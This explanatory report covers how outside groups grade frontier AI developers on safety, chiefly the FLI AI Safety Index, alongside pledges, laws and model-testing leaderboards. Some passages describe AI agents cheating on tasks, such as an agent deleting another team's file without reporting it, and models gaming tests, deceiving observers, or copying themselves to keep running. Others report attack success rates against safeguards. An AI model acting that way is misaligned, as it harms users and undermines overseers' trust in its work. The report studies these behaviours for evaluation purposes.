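# Grading AI Developers on Safety: Incentives, Voluntary Commitments and Published Tests

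## AI developers, their safety promises and those who grade them

Outside organisations grade the companies building the most capable AI systems on how well each guards against serious harm from its own models. A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies from A to F. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the first edition in November 2024. In the latest edition, published in July 2026, no company scored above a C+.

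Much of what the experts grade consists of promises the companies have made since 2023. Nearly all of these are voluntary commitments, which are made publicly and carry no legal penalty if the company breaks them. Binding rules on the same matters began to appear only in 2025, and they cover just part of what the companies have promised.

### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Lists of these companies differ, but the nine in the Index make a workable one. Five are American or American-owned: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are Chinese. Governments have used different lists. Amazon, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia have signed safety pledges as developers of advanced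 models.

### The risks

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Graders cover many of these risks, and nine of the Index's 37 indicators (scored items) concern harms that AI already causes. But the most disputed promises concern rarer and much larger disasters. Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) gave as examples thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

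Companies most often plan for AI models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR. METR is an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

The main fear about biological weapons is that AI models will enable more people to make them. Companies try to define this risk with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic set one such threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree, or similar basic training, to obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released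 models with extra safeguards during 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

AI companies' own security teams have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their cyberattack operations.

Loss of control is a different danger because it needs no malicious user. Anthropic described it in 2023 as models causing destruction by acting on their own against their designers' intent. Some companies therefore test whether a model could copy itself across servers and earn enough money to keep running. A few also look for deception, where a model behaves well under observation while pursuing some other goal. Automated AI research affects all of these dangers because it could produce the next, more capable model before anyone is prepared for it.

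### Why outsiders grade

A developer sees its model before anyone else, runs most of the tests on it and chooses which results to publish. The public usually gets those results in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish a risk report, a periodic document in which they make their case for how large the overall risk from their models is. When governments announced a round of pledges in 2024, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models.

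More access would help, but both the developer and the public may still miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests.

The other reason is that no American statute requires an AI company to obtain a general licence before it trains or releases a model. When Anthropic (2023) announced its safety policy, it likened the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. The comparison is generous in one respect, because an aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until a regulator certifies it.

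That statement needs a qualification, because American practice became stricter during 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The review was voluntary and lasted 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), writing in Lawfare, was treating the administration's framework as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Two months later, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They thought it would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. It is one of three serious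 frontier AI bills before Congress, none of which has passed. The United States may well have something like a licence, but its terms are secret, so a grader cannot use it to check a company's work.

Another reason for grading, according to the Future of Life Institute, is to change companies' incentives. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute hopes to counter this by publishing companies' practices side by side so that customers, legislators and the press can compare them. A low grade is meant to put pressure on a company, but it will only do so if people with influence over the company care about it.

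### Pledges and laws, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at the White House, which published them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release, with some of the testing done by independent experts, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien soon pointed out that the companies had not said how test results would affect the decision to release, and doubted that the pledges would have much force without legislation.

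Two months later, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which did connect testing to decisions. By Anthropic's account, it was the first safety framework from a major AI company. A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. Anthropic credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. It based the policy's structure on the American rules for handling dangerous germs, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. The policy likewise sorted models into levels and attached safeguards to each.

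An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, named safeguards will be in place. Since a company may reach the threshold before it has the safeguards, this leads naturally to a harder promise, called a pause commitment, to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its policy implied such a pause. It also hoped that if its rivals adopted similar policies, the wish to keep up would drive them all to solve safety problems faster, which it called a "race to the top".

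Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. They also agreed that in the most extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later. METR's December 2025 list has twelve companies with published frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen.

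Legal requirements followed in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers, among many other things. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, and all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

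The US government returned to voluntary pledges on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) put the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027, but there is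 no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

Four of the seven companies that went to the White House in July 2023 also signed both the Seoul pledges and the 2026 accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They are also the top four in the July 2026 Index. This overlap is weak evidence, because the Index does not grade the other three companies, and xAI, which signed at Seoul and whose owner signed the 2026 accord, got an F.

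### The graders

Several kinds of organisation now mark these companies, and they do not all mark the same thing.

- The Future of Life Institute grades a company's conduct as a whole, through its panel of experts.
- SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the quality of companies' risk management.
- AI Lab Watch, a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scores what companies do to prevent catastrophes.
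- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores how much a company discloses about its models.
- Academic researchers have taken the text of a set of pledges, broken it into separate items and checked each company's public record against them.
- Testing firms leave the paperwork aside, run the models themselves and compare how they behave.

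None of the graders is a regulator, and they bring their own views. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. This is no reason to dismiss their grades, since people who worry about a danger are often the ones who study it. But a reader who thinks the danger is remote will weigh the same evidence differently.

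### What a grade measures

A company may get a high grade because it is careful, because it is willing to disclose information, or because its circumstances make caution easy. The published grades do not show which of these reasons applies.

The effect of disclosure is the easiest to see. The Index rests mainly on public documents and fills the gaps with a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Those five took the top five places, and the four that did not answer (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four, although Alibaba Cloud missed fifth place by only a hundredth of a point. Perhaps careless companies also tend to disclose less, or perhaps silence itself lowers a company's grade, since a reviewer can hardly give credit for a safeguard nobody has described. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing number of replies "shows that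 they care". That is plausible, but it assumes that disclosure is evidence of care, which is in doubt.

A company's disclosures may also be a poor guide to its conduct. The institute itself warns that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. It calls stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for practice. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that customers can run and adapt the models themselves. It complains that the Index penalises this approach because customers, rather than Mistral, then decide on many of the safety controls.

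Pressure from governments and rivals also affects a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if others do not adopt similar ones. A related argument is that holding back a model prevents little harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one, because the model's marginal risk (the risk it adds to that already posed by other companies' models) is small. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, and some of them cited competitors. A company that does this may care less about safety than it did in 2023, or it may care just as much and face stronger rivals. A reviewer comparing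 its old and new policies will often be unable to tell which.

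## How a company's safety grade is calculated

In the AI Safety Index, experts turn a large file of evidence on each company into a number, and the number into a letter grade. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, and doing so helps show which differences between companies are solid and which come down to a few hundredths of a point.

### From evidence to a letter

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the July 2026 edition, starting from a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 11 April. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard at the time, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

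The institute then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which it groups into six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who find flaws.
- **Current Harms** (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, the handling of serious incidents, and military work.
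- **Safety Frameworks** (4) covers the quality of the company's written policy on severe risks.
- **Existential Safety** (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and Accountability** (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** (10) covers what the company publishes about its models, which voluntary schemes it has joined, and its stance on AI laws.

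The public evidence includes system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April. It says the survey has 35 questions, but the questionnaire has 34, of which 16 are about whistleblowing.

On 3 June the institute closed the file and sent it to seven reviewers. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade, but only in the domains closest to their own expertise. Reviewers follow a short verbal scale. In Existential Safety, for example, a C means a "basic strategy" with limited technical or measurable safeguards, and an F means no credible strategy. Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

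### Anthropic's grade, worked through

The table gives the institute's published letters, scores and grades. The "average of letters" column is recalculated from the six letters in each row.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters | Published score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
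| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
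| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letter grades are therefore worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. They average 2.55, which is lower than the published score of 2.66.

The two differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores, while the letters are rounded. The institute also seems to always round down. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) with a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI missed a D- by 0.05 and got an F. So each value on the scale is the minimum for its letter. If the domain letters work the same way, averaging them should give too low a score for every company. It does, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. Rounding can lower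 a score the most when the grade is an F, which covers everything from 0 up to 0.7.

OpenAI's grade depends on this rule. Its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it has a C on the scorecard. One passage in the full report lists a C+ instead, which is what rounding to the nearest grade would produce. In December 2025 OpenAI had 2.31 and a C+, and the downward arrow beside its name in the new edition marks the fall of 0.03. If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in a given domain, a grade one full letter higher from one of them would have raised its overall score by about 0.024, roughly to the C+ threshold.

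### Which ranks survive a change of weights

The institute weights the six domains equally. A reader who disagrees can estimate a company's score without one domain by multiplying the published score by six, subtracting the domain's score, and dividing by five. The exact domain score is unknown, but it must lie between the minimum for its letter grade and the minimum for the next grade up. Anthropic's total is 15.96, and removing Existential Safety subtracts between 1.3 and 1.7, which gives a new score between 2.85 and 2.93.

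Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta keep the top four places, in that order, in all twelve alternative rankings made by either dropping one domain or counting it twice.

The order in the lower half depends more on how the categories are weighted. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a hundredth of a point apart, and counting Governance twice would almost certainly reverse their order. Without Current Harms, xAI could rise from seventh to as high as fifth. It got an F in that category after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images, including of minors.

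The letter grades are more sensitive than the ranks to which domains are included. Without Existential Safety, Anthropic would have a B-, and the institute could no longer report the Index's best-known finding, that no company scored above a C+. Existential Safety is the weakest domain across the industry, and the institute notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. The institute includes it because it thinks planning for such risks has become urgent, which is a reasonable view.

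Weighting the domains equally also makes some indicators count for far more than others. Three of the four Governance indicators are about whistleblowing. If reviewers weight the four equally, whistleblowing makes up an eighth of the overall grade. On the same assumption, a company's strategy for existential risk makes up a twenty-fourth, and its tests for dangerous abilities a thirty-sixth. Reviewers may well correct for this, but outsiders cannot check, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

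### What the rubric rewards

Three of the ten Information Sharing indicators are closely tied to the institute's own work. A company earns credit for answering the institute's survey, for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, and for its stance on AI safety laws. The statement is an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. To get an A in this domain, a company has to advocate stronger safety standards both in public and to legislators.

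The institute campaigns for all of this. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute recruited public figures to sign the statement. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that approves new drugs. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

Companies differ on these indicators. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, as did a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders signed. Anthropic endorsed the frontier AI laws in California and Illinois, and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI guardrails. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation.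 The reviewers criticised OpenAI's shifting position.

Grading companies on their lobbying is defensible, because a company that helps defeat a good safety law may do more damage than one that fails to run a bug bounty. The statement is harder to justify as an indicator, since a company could think a ban is unwise and still test its models very carefully. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, believes that large companies exaggerate existential risk to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Someone with that view will not earn full credit on these indicators, however well he runs his company.

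Still, the direct effect is small. If reviewers weight the ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one indicator adds about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Doing so on all three adds 0.2, which is less than the smallest gap among the top four companies (0.27). But the effect could matter near a cut-off. Under the same assumption, full credit for answering the survey would have raised xAI's grade from an F to a D-.

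The institute also asks its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards instead of against one another, and it expects the same of every company whatever its size or country. Anthropic might have an A if the institute graded on a curve, but the argument for absolute standards is that the best company in a field may still be unsafe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is as low as one in a hundred million, which he likens to the requirement for nuclear reactors. He said in a press release by Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

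Unlike Russell's standard, the grading scales contain no numbers, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a plan is a "basic strategy" (a C) or a "weak strategy" (a D). The reviewers complain that companies rarely set numerical thresholds in their safety frameworks, and the same complaint applies to the Index.

### What the reviewers cannot see

The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies claim, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". It also has difficulty telling whether a company that discloses little about its safety work is doing little. The grades omit some important matters, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, which companies rarely publish. The institute also warns that it may undervalue safety culture.

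The institute checks each company's whistleblowing policy against 29 items and scores each item from 0 to 10. It gives 0 where it has no information, so a company that discloses little gets a low mark. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI got 1.0, mostly for its answers to the previous survey. DeepSeek and Z.ai got zero. Z.ai had answered the survey but skipped the section on whistleblowing, and the institute found no public policy. Z.ai may have no policy or an unpublished one.

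Companies may also have reasons for silence that have little to do with safety. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. A company under such an instruction seems unlikely to answer an American advocacy group's questionnaire. China also has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, and its companies are not eligible for the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, one of those in the Information Sharing domain. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain and leaves them to decide how much allowance to make.

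A company can also have a good written policy and still behave badly. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored nearly as well as OpenAI's, yet Meta was enforcing an agreement that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from criticising the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers held this against Meta, but they knew about it only because newspapers had reported the dispute. They would probably not learn of a similar dispute that a company settled quietly.

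A grade goes out of date quickly. The reviewers looked at tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies had announced more capable models by the end of June, before the institute published the grades.

### How far raters disagree

Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed, though their comments suggest they sometimes did. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation.

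Much better evidence comes from a neighbouring field, the rating of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Several agencies sell these ratings to investors. *Aggregate Confusion*, by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

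To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories, and estimated how each agency combined the categories into a rating. This let them split the disagreement into three sources:

- **Measurement** accounted for 56%. Two agencies assess the same thing, such as labour practices, and reach different results.
- **Scope** accounted for 38%. One agency includes a topic that another leaves out.
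- **Weight** accounted for only 6%. Agencies differ over how much each topic should count.

They also found a rater effect: an agency that thought well of a firm overall tended to score it higher in each separate category.

All the Index's reviewers get the same indicators and the same file, so the panel avoids disagreement over scope, but its members can still disagree over measurement and weight. Dropping or doubling a domain tests only the weights, which mattered least in the ESG study, so the stability of the top four is only partly reassuring. A second panel could accept the same weights and still produce different grades because it judged the same practices more or less favorably. A reviewer who distrusts a company may also mark it down in every domain. The institute could let outsiders check for this rater effect by publishing the individual grades without the reviewers' names.

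The comparison is imperfect. The ESG agencies rated hundreds of firms, many presumably similar, whereas the nine AI companies include some that publish long safety reports and some that publish almost nothing. Any sensible panel would probably put Anthropic above Mistral. The panel's members also share many concerns about AI, so they may agree with one another more than the agencies did without being more accurate.

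Agreement between different organizations that grade AI companies would not settle the matter either, because they use some of the same material. The institute takes its indicators for Safety Frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers assign the scores. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research.

### Four editions

The summary of the Future of Life Institute's first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, is dated 11 December 2024, but the institute's list of past editions lists the edition under November. The institute has since published three more editions, each adding a company.

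| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
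| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

All five American companies scored higher in the second edition than in the first, with OpenAI up 0.78 and Anthropic up 0.51. Some of this rise may reflect real improvement, but the scores cannot show how much because the grading method also changed. The number of indicators fell from 42, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, to 34 in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), and the panel shrank from seven reviewers to six.

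Anthropic's score has barely changed since July 2025, while DeepSeek's nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. DeepSeek's safety practices seem unlikely to have changed that much in a year. A change in the reviewers, or in how they interpreted limited evidence, is at least as plausible an explanation. Only four of the six reviewers from July 2025 were still on the panel a year later.

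Comparisons between the last two editions are more reliable, because the institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025, added two, and left the panel largely unchanged. Both new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain, so scores in that domain are less comparable than scores in the others.

Grades for Existential Safety have barely changed. The highest in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was Anthropic's D+. In July 2026 the highest was still a D+, which Anthropic now shared with OpenAI.

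### Whether grading changes what companies do

The institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies, and the easiest response to observe is whether they answer the survey. Tegmark told Axios that there was little or no interest at first, and that more than half the companies now take part. He is right about current participation, but the number of companies answering stayed at five in the last two editions, out of eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026.

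Meta, which Kulp described in December as the only American holdout, answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began, according to the institute. From the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In Information Sharing, Meta rose from a D- to a D+ and xAI fell from a C to a D. In Governance, where companies can use the survey to give details of a private whistleblowing policy, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F.

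This is what we would expect if answering the survey raises a company's grade, but there are only two cases, and much else changed at both companies. Meta published a fuller safety framework and a long report on the risks of its Muse Spark model, and reviewers thought its new AI leadership took the risks more seriously. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

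There is less evidence that the grades have changed companies' policies. When Kulp reported that companies had made some improvements, Tegmark's example was Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Seven months later, Google DeepMind still had not made its whistleblower policy public. It had described the policy to the institute through the survey, which helps the reviewers but does not mean that employees are better protected.

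Other companies revised their whistleblowing policies after the December 2025 edition. OpenAI updated its public policy in January 2026. In February, Anthropic added new channels for reporting breaches of its safety framework, and it told the institute that the update was meant to fit the framework's latest version. Meta said it was writing new procedures.

The timing of Meta's new reporting procedures suggests that either the Index or California's Senate Bill 53 could have prompted them. The law requires frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Meta told the institute that employees could use the procedures to report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law uses the same phrase, so Meta's lawyers seem to have been working from the statute, and the Index may have had no influence.

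Safety frameworks raise the same problem. Five of the nine companies have published one, and several have expanded theirs since the first edition. Seven months before that edition, all five had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. The institute itself links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

The four companies at the top of the Index have all weakened their promises to pause, and reviewers criticised them for it. They might have weakened them further without the Index, but nobody can observe that.

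If companies respond to grades, they may well choose the easiest response. The Future of Life Institute gives most companies a list of ways to improve their scores with what it calls "relatively modest effort". Some of the items are very demanding, such as Anthropic restoring its earlier promise to pause. Others mainly require a document, such as a whistleblower policy. A company could publish one within weeks and get credit for it long before anyone knows whether it protects people.

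A better test would be whether graded companies adopted the recommended policies sooner than similar companies that the institute leaves out, such as Amazon and Microsoft. It would need to focus on policies that no law requires. Internal emails or employee testimony could also show that managers changed something because of a grade. For now, the most direct evidence is Tegmark's remark to Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He is in a position to hear about such discussions, but he also runs the organisation that gives the grades.

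## Grades based on tests of the models

A company can raise its mark in the AI Safety Index by publishing more and answering a survey. Testing organisations give every company's models the same tasks and grade only what the models do, so even a company that discloses nothing gets a score. Three such schemes appeared in the second half of 2026, two of them on 1 December.

### How often agents cheat

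The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and has reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that the items do not end up in developers' training data.

The benchmark that drew the most press attention measures reward hacking, which here means cheating by an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal while defeating its purpose, or oversteps a limit it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

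Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows nine of the results beside each developer's grade in the July 2026 Index.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Developer's Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | C |
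| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

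The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it clearly cheats less than Grok 4.7 in these scenarios. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score is just below that range and Gemini 4 Neon's is just above it, and those scores are uncertain too, so the exact order of the first few models probably means little.

Averaging also hides where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of work, but that wouldn't help with the second model. Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, so customers can check where a model cheated.

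Deleting a colleague's file is a small offence, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a worry that a model with this habit will do more damage when more is at stake. Anthropic published some evidence for this in August. According to Faisal, the company found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

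### One grade, very different models

Google DeepMind has a single grade in the Index, a C, but its models' test results differ widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That difference of 54.8 percentage points is larger than the 50.1-point difference between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. The two Google scores average 35.4%, which is far from either model's score.

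Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Neon, so size or age may explain much of the difference. But size and age can't fully explain the spread within one company, because Neon and Hydrogen both belong to the Gemini 4 family and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Anthropic's models differ less, though Claude Opus 5 still cheated about three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

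Grading a company on these results requires deciding which of its models to count. The best model shows what the company can build, but the worst is arguably better evidence about its conduct, since the company chose to sell it. Weighting each model by usage would estimate harm better than either, and a cheap model may well have more users than an expensive one.

This matters little to a business choosing a model, because the business can look up the score of the product it plans to buy. The company's grade is more useful to a legislator or an employee. Nobody can learn from running a developer's models whether it protects whistleblowers or would delay a release over a bad test result.

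### Whether safeguards hold

The other two schemes deal mainly with misuse, where the danger comes from the person using the model. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, launched its ranking on 29 July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards against people seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models under the same conditions. It scores each model by the estimated cost to an attacker of reliably getting past its safeguards, so a higher figure is better.

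Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest model and the strongest two. FAR.AI warns that its results do not certify the strongest two as secure, because it tested a representative set of attacks, not every existing one.

Developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. FAR.AI points out that this can show improvement without showing whether the new model is secure or how it compares with rival models. It also argues that an attacker who is refused by one model will try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model available. If that is right, a high grade for the most careful company is only modestly reassuring.

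Gray Swan tests similar safeguards on 54 models and measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 15 times would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 62% chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies can close the accounts of people who keep trying. Still, Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

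A model could get a perfect score on tests like these by refusing every request, which would make it useless. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, introduces a ranking designed to address this problem. The ranking, called the Safety Index but unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's, gives each model both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

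Suppose a hypothetical grade gives two thirds of its weight to refusing harmful requests and one third to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score about 67 out of 100, while a model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones would score about 92.

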